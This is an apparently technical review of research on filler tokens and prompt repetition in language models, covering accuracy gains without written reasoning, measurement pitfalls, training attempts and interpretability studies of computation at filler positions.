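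Repetition improved GPT-4o's results on Leviathan and colleagues' tests but not on either of Greenblatt's, where it got 19.2% of the competition problems right with one copy and 19.1% with five. The most likely reason is that repetition can help in two ways. Reading the prompt again after seeing the question helps a model find and match information in it, and even weaker models can benefit from that. The maths problems are short and need little searching, so a model has to use the extra copies for calculation, which GPT-4o apparently could not do. The procedures also differed, because Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason but, as far as Greenblatt could tell, did not force an immediate answer.

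The effect may also depend on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) found that repeating only the question did not change accuracy on three sets of reading and knowledge questions, HotPotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. When a passage comes before the question, repeating only the question does not change the model's vectors for the passage. The passage would have to appear again after the question for its vectors to reflect the question.

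Greenblatt saw a large effect of this kind in a lookup task. The prompt contained complete tables, such as a list of physics Nobel Prize winners by year, and the model had to follow a chain of entries from one table to the next. This required exact matching but no outside knowledge. When the prompt repeated the problem and its tables, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links without a mistake and four links more than 75% of the time.

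A further result complicates the idea that repetition works by adding computation. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right with one copy of the question and no solved examples. Five copies without examples raised this to 84.7%, and adding ten solved examples to the five copies raised it only to 85.7%, so repetition was substituting for the examples. Greenblatt does not know why. Both may make it clearer to the model what sort of answer the prompt calls for, which would help even if the model did no more calculation.

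### Questions that depend on recalled facts

The lookup tables gave the model all the information it needed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a harder test in which the model must recall each fact and use it to find the next before it writes anything. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

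Models can get questions like these right by luck or because the two facts often appear together in their training data. To limit this, Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and chose types of question with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Opus 4.5 knew the individual facts, answering correctly 99.7% of the time when asked for one hop at a time.

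With a count to 300 after the question, the gains were larger than on the maths problems:

| Model | Two hops: plain | Filler | Three hops: plain | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On four-hop questions, every model stayed at or near the level of guessing.

The Gemini figures, unlike the Claude ones, may be inflated by hidden reasoning. Google does not let users switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt prefilled the reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. OpenRouter might have failed to return some of the reasoning, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%. The results are more credible because replies were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves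 little room for reasoning, and because Gemini failed on the four-hop questions, which it should have solved easily with hidden reasoning.

One of the questions dates from January 2023, when Leo Gao, who expected language models to keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, posted two questions on a prediction market to test this. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Leonhard Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, or lead). Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it, while Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Results on a single question can overstate a model's ability, however, and on a larger set of the same form, Gemini got 36% right with filler.

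Brauer and colleagues extended these tests to models whose weights are public, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Neither had gone through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Three of the four tasks start from a recalled fact:

- In the first, the model adds a given number to a fact, as in Mozart's age at death plus 93.
- In the second, it adds two atomic numbers.
- In the third, it has to recall a name and pick out a letter of it, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is h.

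For the first task, they kept only facts that the model gave correctly at least three times out of four when asked for each one separately, so most errors should come from the combined question and not from missing facts.

The fourth task needs no outside knowledge. The prompt defines several variables with meaningless names and asks for a value that depends on one of them. For example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the model must find twice *cad* minus 29. The intermediate results are 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. Other variables in the list are irrelevant, so the model must also pick out the right ones.

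| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

In each pair, the first figure is without filler and the second is with it. Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations because its accuracy on the original was too low to measure a gain well, so the two models' results on that row are not comparable. The prompts included five solved examples with filler in them, and the question sets ranged from 637 to 1,500 questions. On the equations, every length of filler that Brauer and colleagues tried produced a significant gain.

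Their tests of placement are relevant to the proposal, made by the reader of the Redwood experiment, that strange text improves GPT-4's answers merely by disrupting the model's usual behavior. Filler before the question is just as strange as filler after it, but it did not improve answers. A similar comparison with GPT-4 on GSM8K would have helped settle the earlier dispute.

### Gains on step-by-step problems

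The largest gain in the table is on the equations, where filler nearly doubled accuracy for both models. This is surprising because the equations require a chain of dependent steps, and filler adds no layers in which to take more steps. The two-hop questions are also chains. Adding two atomic numbers seems much better suited to parallel work, since the model can look up both facts at the same time, yet DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on that task.

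These results are consistent with the depth limit. A model with about 60 layers can fit a few lookups or small calculations into a single pass, and DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equations even without filler. The limit restricts how long a chain of steps can be, but a model can complete chains within that limit more or less reliably. Greenblatt notes that filler can help with maths problems that consist mainly of dependent steps. The extra positions might, for example, let the model look up the right variable more reliably.

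The results on four-hop questions are consistent with this. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop and three-hop questions, which it could already sometimes answer, but brought no model clearly above guessing on four-hop questions. It is hard to locate the limit exactly from so few hops, and a stronger model might handle four. Accuracy without filler also depends on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to better-known kinds of facts, Opus 4 got 52% right with filler instead of 31%.

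The small gain on sums of atomic numbers is harder to explain without looking inside the model. Filler can help with addition, since it made the same model much better at adding a number to one recalled fact. A larger gain on these sums is also possible, since Kimi K2 gained eight points on them.

### Filler that the model writes

In the Redwood experiment, the models had to write their own filler, while in most later experiments the researcher put it in the prompt. If filler works by giving the model positions to compute at, it should not matter much who writes it, as long as the model can write it without mistakes. Brauer and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2.

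When Kimi K2.5 had to answer without written reasoning, adding filler to the prompt raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two atomic numbers and from 31% to 46% on the equations. These results are for the kind of filler that worked best on each task, which slightly overstates the gains compared with a kind chosen in advance. But with 1,000 questions per task, the gains are too large for that choice to explain.

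Brauer and colleagues then let the model write the filler for the equations. The model skipped the dots and answered immediately in 21% of 1,300 attempts, wrote the wrong number of dots in 7%, and reasoned openly in 1%. On the 927 attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots, and 45.8% with a count to 25.

The gain was 17 points when the model wrote the count itself, though some of that may come from leaving out the failed attempts. Filler in the prompt gave a similar gain of 15 points with no attempts left out, so the gain does not seem to depend on whether the model writes the tokens itself.

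Filler takes longer to process when the model writes it than when it is in the prompt, because the software can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate the model's own tokens one after another. A model that writes 25 dots therefore needs 25 more forward passes before its answer, the same number it would need to write 25 tokens of reasoning.

### The gain next to written reasoning

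Filler improved Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by only about an eighth as much as ordinary reasoning did. With reasoning, the model scored 90.6% on those problems, and 97.6% on the ones it had rated as no harder than a challenging middle-school question.

Greenblatt also measured the gain by how long the problems take people. Opus 4.5 estimated how long a strong high-school competitor would need for each problem, and Greenblatt used these estimates to find the length of problem that each model could solve 50% of the time without writing anything down. Among the models able to benefit, repeating the problem increased that length by a factor of about 1.3, and the gain from filler levelled off at about the same factor. This figure is rough because it relies on a model's time estimates. For example, if a model can solve half of the problems that take a person three minutes, repetition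 lets it solve half of those that take about four.

Filler also falls well short of reasoning on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine recalled facts. When it could reason, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of these questions correctly, including the four-hop ones that no model could answer immediately. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at answering immediately, reached 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions.

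Filler and repetition add little delay when they are in the prompt. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt did not lengthen the replies, and it did not measurably slow them except with Claude models given very long prompts. Repetition may therefore be worth using when an application needs a short, fast answer and reasoning is off. With step-by-step reasoning, most of the advantage disappeared. Repetition improved results in five of 28 comparisons, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because a model that reasons in writing often begins by restating the question anyway.

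## What the effect of filler depends on, and when it does harm

### The model and the task

Filler can help a model on one task and do nothing for it on another. Baherwani and colleagues made the widest comparison, with 13 models and three kinds of computer-generated problem. The models had to multiply two four-digit numbers, work out arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, or read a short piece of code and count the variables it assigns values to. The researchers chose four-digit numbers because, without reasoning, most of the models got more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right but could not multiply five-digit numbers.

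Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the filler was a count to 100. The table shows six of the models. It leaves out the code task because most of the models got nearly every question right.

| Model | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Multiplication: plain | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
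| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so GLM-5's three-point loss on multiplication could be due to chance. The gains for Opus 4.5 are far too large to be due to chance, and they are consistent with Greenblatt's earlier result for the same model.

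Filler can only help a model that has room to improve, and Gemini 3 Flash had almost none on multiplication. A model also seems to need some ability at the task to begin with. Six open-weight models scored below 25% on arithmetic without filler, and none gained more than 1.5 points with it, which fits the depth limit.

The starting score alone doesn't determine whether filler helps. DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic, but filler raised Sonnet's score by 8.7 points and didn't raise DeepSeek's. Kimi K2.5 didn't improve on arithmetic either, although filler had raised its score by 15 points on the equations that Brauer and colleagues used. Brauer and colleagues also found that filler raised the score of a larger Qwen model, Qwen 3 480B, from 43% to 47% on picking letters out of recalled names but didn't improve its addition.

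A model that cannot use filler may still benefit from seeing the question repeated. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 31.6% to 35.8% when the prompt stated the problem five times. When the filler was a count to 300, the score rose only to 32.7%, a gain that could be due to chance.

### Small models and multiple-choice questions

The weakest models in Greenblatt's data showed no measurable gain. GPT-3.5 stayed at 6.7% on arithmetic, and Claude 3 Haiku went from 5.5% to 6.5%. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, report the opposite pattern. They tested open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the smallest, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained up to 12.4 points.

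Their questions came mainly from two multiple-choice sets, MMLU (57 subjects) and ARC (science). The table shows accuracy with and without 64 spaces before the word "Answer:".

| Model | MMLU: plain | 64 spaces | ARC: plain | 64 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.0% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
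| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 78.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.7% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most because the extra positions make up for their limited capacity. When the filler is spaces, the evidence for this comes mostly from SmolLM2, since the next smallest model lost accuracy on both sets.

The scoring method may explain much of SmolLM2's gain. Jang and colleagues gave the models no solved examples, and on these questions they took the option letter the model rated most probable as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. A small model may favour one letter whatever the question, and any added text that weakens this bias will raise its score. Greenblatt's test required an exact number, and ten examples had already shown the model the format, so filler could not help a weak model that couldn't do the calculation by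 weakening such a bias.

Greenblatt's results give this some support. Repeating the question helped Opus 4.5 far more when the prompt had no solved examples, so some gains without examples may have little to do with calculation. But SmolLM2 also had the largest gains on two sets of maths problems where it had to write the answer, and a preference for certain letters can't explain those. However, those prompts included the worked solution from the dataset, so the model had little to do beyond extracting the result. A simple test would be to shuffle the answer options or add a few solved examples, and see how much of the multiple-choice gain remains.

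Jang and colleagues also tested when the benefit appears, using published training snapshots of OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score. The harm disappeared only in the last stage, which makes up less than a tenth of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the line breaks raised the score by about one point, or about 12 questions. They infer that a model needs broad exposure to text before it can use the extra positions. The model may instead just have become harder to confuse with blank lines, which would explain why the harm ended but not the small gain.

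### The kind of filler and the solved examples

Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 types of filler on Opus 4.5, including number sequences, lists of animals and colours, dummy Latin and random characters. Nearly all of them helped and none did harm, but the size of the gain varied. On arithmetic, counting added 11.2 points and repeating the word "pause" added 6.7. Random characters helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

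For Qwen3-235B, the type of filler matters more on some tasks than on others. With ten solved examples, all 17 types improved its counting of variables in code, and none improved its arithmetic. On multiplication, some types helped and others hurt.

The order of the filler can matter too. Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 add a given number to a recalled fact, and found that dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters left accuracy around 10 points lower, though still higher than with no filler. The scrambled versions contained the same kinds of symbol, so the model seems to do better with a sequence it can easily predict.

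Some tokens are bad filler for nearly every model. Jang and colleagues tried the padding token, which software uses to bring short inputs up to a common length. Adding more than 64 of them sharply lowered scores in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. That model has no padding token, so the software used its end-of-text token instead, which was the best filler for that model. Training normally ignores padding, which is probably why the other models' scores fell.

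The effect of filler can reverse when the prompt includes solved examples. When Qwen3-235B multiplied without examples, filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered its accuracy. With ten examples, the types of filler that had lowered accuracy most gave the largest gains, and the types that had helped most became harmful.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the effect depends jointly on the filler and the preceding text, but they don't establish why the order reverses. Part of the reason may be that, without examples, the model mistakes a string of digits after a multiplication problem for part of the problem or an attempt at the answer. A list of fruit is harder to mistake for either. Ten examples in which the same digits come before a correct answer would prevent this confusion. That would explain why the digits stop doing harm, but not why they become the best filler.

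The reversal also matters less than it sounds, because examples make the types' effects more alike. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the effect across the 17 types was 5.2 points with no examples and 1.2 points with ten. The average effect was under one point in both cases. At another tested length, filler lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with no examples but raised it by 2.1 points with one. With two examples, all 17 types helped and the average gain was 3.0 points. The gain fell to 1.4 points with 20 examples.

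An experiment that tests one kind of filler without examples could therefore find that it does harm, while another experiment that uses the same model and problems but includes a couple of examples finds that filler helps.

### How much filler, and where it goes

Most of the gain comes from a small amount of filler. The table shows Greenblatt's results on arithmetic as the count gets longer.

| Filler | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
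|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 36.8% | 15.8% |
| Count to 30 | 56.5% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| Count to 100 | 58.7% | 42.5% | 14.3% |
| Count to 300 | 57.5% | 42.3% | 14.5% |
| Count to 1,000 | 55.5% | 39.2% | 11.0% |

Counting to 30 gave Opus 4.5 about four-fifths of its largest gain. With a count to 1,000, both Claude models kept only part of the benefit. GPT-4.1 never benefited, and its score fell by nearly five points with the long count, which is probably more than chance on 600 problems. On the competition problems, Claude Opus 4 gained seven points with a count to 300 but less than four with a count to 3,000. Brauer and colleagues also saw gains level off and then shrink with very long filler.

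Very long filler can reduce small open models to roughly chance accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on MMLU with 512 spaces, its best result with this filler. It scored 64.4% with 1,024 spaces, 32.5% with 2,048 and 25.7% with 8,192, which is about what guessing among four options would give. The model can read about 131,000 tokens at once, so the prompts were not too long for it. Jang and colleagues attribute the drop to how rarely such long runs of one character appear in training data. Opus 4.5 may do better because it is a much stronger model, or because its filler was a count, which is less repetitive than thousands of spaces.

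The position of the filler matters as much as its length. Jang and colleagues got much worse results when they put it after the word "Answer:" instead of before, because the model then tended to continue the filler. For Opus 4.5, repeating "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 points when the same words came before it. On arithmetic, filler before the problem lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Neither 1.6-point change is distinguishable from zero.

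*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) did find gains from filler before the question. The researchers inserted a long run of symbols, such as slashes, between the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the question. They tested six open models on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and averaged each model's scores over five runs. All 12 averages rose, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME.

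The AIME gains are less impressive than they look, because that set has only 30 problems. A rise of 5.2 points over five runs is about eight more correct answers out of 150. Shi and colleagues note that the result varies with the type, length and position of the symbols, so the gains could come from picking a setting that happened to work. The best model scored 81% on MATH-500, so the models were almost certainly writing out their working, unlike those in the immediate-answer tests. If the gains are real, extra room to calculate can't explain them, because the model processes the filler before it sees the question.

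### When filler changes the form of the answer

Filler sometimes changes the kind of reply a model gives, and the score then depends on how the researcher treats replies in the wrong form. This may explain some of the largest gains and losses in the literature.

The problem is clearest in Qwen3.5-397B. When Baherwani and colleagues ran the model on their own servers, it got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right with ten solved examples and no filler.

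| Filler (about 100 tokens) | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| The word "pause" | −78.9 |
| Names of animals | −90.6 |

Lists of fruit, colours and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) also brought accuracy to nearly zero. This happened because the model abandoned the short answer format after a list of words and produced long stretches of text, not because it had lost the ability to multiply. When the researchers mixed animal names into a Fibonacci sequence, making up a quarter of the filler with names was enough to cause outputs so long that the server timed out.

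The effect of filler can even depend on how a company or researcher runs the model. Through OpenRouter, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler and 99.2% with counting.

The clearest loss in Greenblatt's data may have a similar cause. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with a count to 100 as filler, far more than chance would explain. But stating the problem ten times raised the arithmetic score to 68.3%, and filler raised the model's score on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, its predecessor, gained 13.6 points from filler on the same arithmetic problems.

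Greenblatt marked any Gemini reply that contained reasoning as wrong, and in the later test of multi-hop questions, the Gemini models returned reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler and repetition than with others. If the whole loss on arithmetic came from replies marked wrong for this reason, the filler must have triggered reasoning in about 40% of the replies that would otherwise have counted. Greenblatt doesn't report how often the model returned reasoning on the arithmetic problems, so the filler may have made its calculations worse.

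Baherwani and colleagues discarded replies with open reasoning instead of marking them wrong, which can produce the opposite error. Their abstract gives 13 points as the largest benefit from filler, but their comparison of models includes a 30-point rise for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. The next largest rise there is 11.2 points, for Opus 4.5.

Without prefilling, the researchers couldn't make Opus 4.6 answer immediately. When they asked it to write a count before answering, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies. Models do this more on hard problems, so the replies without reasoning come mostly from easy ones.

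This selection effect can be large. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 60%. If a filler prompt leads it to reason openly on every hard problem, and the researcher discards those replies, its measured accuracy rises to 90% even though the filler did not improve its calculations.

The standard errors reported for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic suggest that, out of 1,000 problems, about 400 replies were scored without filler and only about 80 with it. On multiplication, the standard errors imply that nearly every reply was scored, so the model's 7-point gain, from 65.7% to 72.8%, is more believable.

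Opus 4.5 does accept prefilling, so we can estimate the error. When the model was free to reason openly, it did so in 61% of replies, and the replies without open reasoning were 67.4% correct. Prefilling "Answer:" cut open reasoning to under 1% of replies, and accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%. Counting only the replies without open reasoning had therefore added about ten points to measured accuracy, nearly as much as the filler did.

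### Training a model to use filler

Qwen3-235B gains little from filler in a prompt, so Baherwani and colleagues tried to train it to gain more. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote filler of its choice, gave an answer and received a reward only if the answer was correct.

The model soon began to use some types of filler much more than others. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruit within about 30 training steps, but on arithmetic it was still switching between types late in training. These choices did little for its accuracy. On multiplication, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts was only about one percentage point higher than without filler.

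Training raised the model's multiplication accuracy without examples or filler from 42.0% to 66.5%. But on a test of 10,000 problems after training, the model scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model's preferences also didn't predict which filler would help. The NATO alphabet raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards.

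The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler that Opus 4.5 had written before its answers. The model learned to reproduce the filler and got better at the problems, but it did equally well without the filler. This is unsurprising, because a count to 100 looks the same whatever Opus 4.5 computed while writing it. Neither of these methods provided training targets for the intermediate steps, which the 3SUM models and Aichberger and Hochreiter's memory blocks had.

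A smaller experiment, *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* (2026), had a similar outcome with ordinary text. Its author put a copy of every token after the original, so that "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown", and measured how well four models that had only been pretrained predicted the real tokens. At first, the copies made predictions much worse. Fine-tuning on text with copies removed most of this damage, but the models rarely did better than they had on normal text, apart from a marginal improvement in a DeepSeek model. Fine-tuning on the same text without copies changed nothing, so the choice of text didn't explain the results. The author trained only a small set of added weights and suggests that longer training, or training the whole model, might work better.

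## What happens inside a model while it reads filler

Scores show whether filler helps a model, but not why. Researchers have offered three explanations. The model may work on the question at the filler positions and use the results when it answers, as the comment on Redwood Research's blog described. The filler may instead shift the model's activations in a way that doesn't depend on the question. Or it may act as a cue from which the model infers what kind of text it is reading and what form the answer should take, much as it does from the wording of a prompt.

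The explanations predict different results when researchers interfere with the filler:

| Experiment | Work on the question | General shift | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | No gain | A gain is possible | A gain is possible |
| Copy the filler's stored states from another question | The answer moves towards the other question's answer | No such movement | No such movement |
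| Stop the filler from attending to the question | The gain disappears | The gain remains | The gain remains |
| Use a different kind of filler | Little change | Repetitive filler works best | Large changes are possible |

Different explanations may hold for different models and tasks. Finding intermediate results at the filler positions does not show that they contribute to the answer, because a model may compute things there that it never uses.

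### The sum of two atomic numbers

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 while the models answered questions. In one question, the models had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The label "Filler:", a row of dots and the word "Answer:" followed the question.

The researchers used the logit lens to find out what the vectors at the dots contain. At the end of a forward pass, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers and other positions. This often gives sensible results because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so vectors from earlier layers have roughly the same format as final ones. The researchers kept only the scores for numbers and checked how often the highest-scoring number was one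 of the two atomic numbers or their sum.

DeepSeek V3 got 244 of 1,000 sums right with ten dots. For those 244, the table shows where each value was easiest to read.

| Value | Place | How often it was the top number |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

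The two facts therefore appear one after the other along the filler, and the sum appears at the end, close to the last of about 60 layers. Without dots, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the atomic numbers are fainter and not in order. The researchers found the same arrangement in Kimi K2, with counting instead of dots, and with longer filler.

The researchers measured attention on a simpler task, in which DeepSeek V3 adds a given number to one recalled fact. With or without dots, the answer position gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples. Without dots, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With dots, that share falls to 3% or 4%, and the dots get 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots, so information can pass from the question through the dots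 to the answer.

Ten dots take nearly all of their 13% of attention from the question, so the model seems to attend to them in place of the question. Some loss is automatic, because attention weights add up to 100% and any new token takes a share. But if the dots took their 13% evenly from everything else, the question's share would fall only to about 14%.

Jang and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 3 4B. They looked at a question about the enzyme creatine kinase that the model got right only after they added 16 spaces. In the middle layers, some of the spaces attended to the word "kinase", and in layer 23 of 34 they attended strongly to option D, the correct answer. This is weak evidence, because they chose an example where filler had helped. Across the whole of MMLU, adding 16 spaces lowered the model's score from 60.0% to 57.5%.

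### Copying the dots from another question

Attention shows where a model can get information, and the logit lens shows some of that information, but the model's answer might not depend on it. Brauer and colleagues therefore changed the activations at the dots and checked whether the answer changed too.

They used pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, the target question might be Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor question the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. They ran the model on both, then replaced the keys and values stored at the target's dots with those from the donor's dots, leaving the rest of the target's prompt unchanged. If the dots provided only a general shift or a cue, the swap should not make 107 more likely.

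Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer typically rose from 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of pairs where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. Complete swaps may be rare because the prompt still contains the question about Mozart, which the copied dots have to outweigh.

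The dots also hold values that the model has calculated. In the equations task, where every number comes from the prompt, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of the 409 pairs but matched the donor's in only 6%, so most of the new answers were neither the original nor the donor's.

For sums of two atomic numbers, the researchers used pairs that differed in only one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and gold plus carbon. With 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions, and at 12 of them the researchers could read the first atomic number reasonably often with the logit lens. The table shows the results when the first element differed and the researchers copied only some of the positions.

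| Positions copied | Places gained by the donor's answer | Complete swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

When the second element differed instead, the 16 positions where its number was readable accounted for 49 of the 58 places gained. The logit lens therefore identifies the positions that affect the answer, which makes its readings much more credible.

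These experiments show that the answer depends on what the model computes at the dots about the question, but they don't fully explain why accuracy improves. If the model merely moved its usual calculation onto the dots, copying them would have the same effect, even if the model answered no better than before.

### What goes wrong in a wrong answer

When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, those atomic numbers were still the top two numbers 55% of the time, compared with 34% when it got the sum right. The correct sum was among the top two in only 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of right ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The atomic numbers fill the top two places more often in wrong answers because the sum rarely takes one of them. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model recalls both atomic numbers but fails to add them.

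The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, since a model that gives a wrong answer is unlikely to have the right one in its last layers. The presence of both facts is stronger evidence. By contrast, when the task was to pick out a letter of a capital city's name, the name was among DeepSeek V3's top two words for 48% of wrong answers and 58% of right ones, so the model probably failed to recall the capital in some cases.

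This may explain why dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums of atomic numbers by only three points. The dots give the model more room to recall the facts, but recall usually wasn't the step that failed. The two numbers are easiest to read around layer 50, which leaves few layers for the addition, and dots add no layers. This explanation is tentative because the numbers may be present earlier in a form that the logit lens does not detect, and because Kimi K2 gained more from filler despite failing in the same way.

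### A forward pass spread over the dots

The equations task allows a direct comparison between filler and written reasoning. In the earlier example, the model starts from 50 and has to find 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 such questions without filler, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning.

Without filler, the whole chain of values appears at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its working, each value appears just before the model writes it.

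The depth limit explains the difference. The model has no written "79" to feed back in, so any step that uses 79 has to happen in a higher layer than the step that produced it, regardless of which dot it happens at. Computation over filler therefore resembles an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions. However, the comparison is based on averaged heat maps for a single task, and the researchers do not claim that the two kinds of computation use different algorithms.

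It is still unclear why spreading the work out improves accuracy. The model may get several chances to recall a fact or find the right variable, so a miss at one dot matters less. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model could explore several candidate answers within the filler. They base this on their reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-235B became more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts but hardly more likely to solve it in a single attempt. They have no direct evidence for this and suggest testing it by sampling several answers from the same stored filler states.

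### Recovering the hidden steps

The dots look the same whatever the model computes at them, so the text doesn't show the computation. Brauer and colleagues could recover much of it from the model's vectors without knowing the correct values in advance.

Their method applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. It then subtracts each token's average score across questions to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question is. It adds up the remaining scores across layers and positions and keeps the top 50 tokens. The researchers gave this list to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question, and asked what the model had been thinking about. One list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np", which points to boron (atomic number 5) and neptunium (atomic number 93).

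On questions the models answered correctly, Sonnet's top two guesses included the hidden values 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. Without Sonnet, the values were the top tokens of the right type in 35% to 85% of cases. When the researchers gave Sonnet a list from a different question, it was right only about 1% of the time.

Sonnet may have supplied some of the answers from its own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random numbers, Sonnet's success fell from 82% to 39%, which they take as evidence that Sonnet picks from the numbers on the list. But 39% is still high, and Sonnet can presumably work out an atomic number from an element's name. It could not do the same with the equations, because their variables have meaningless names. There, the main intermediate value was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases,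 and Sonnet added almost nothing.

The method has so far worked on simple tasks whose steps are single numbers or names. It would miss anything the model represents in a form unrelated to its vocabulary. It also requires access to the model's vectors, so outside researchers cannot use it on Claude or Gemini.

### A general shift in activations

Shi and colleagues set out to explain a different observation, the gains on maths problems from a long run of slashes before the question.

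Their explanation begins with attention in the first layer. The slashes take some of each question token's attention, which shrinks the original mixture of values, and add values of their own. Because all the slashes are the same, they add nearly the same vector everywhere:

$$\text{new output} \approx \lambda \times \text{old output} + b$$

Here λ is less than one, and b is the slashes' contribution. The result then passes into the small network in the same layer, where each unit produces a number called an activation. With the slashes, fewer activations are close to zero and more are large. The researchers think this helps with reasoning because digits, operators and conjunctions have more near-zero activations than other tokens. The model may therefore represent some of the most important parts of a maths problem too weakly.

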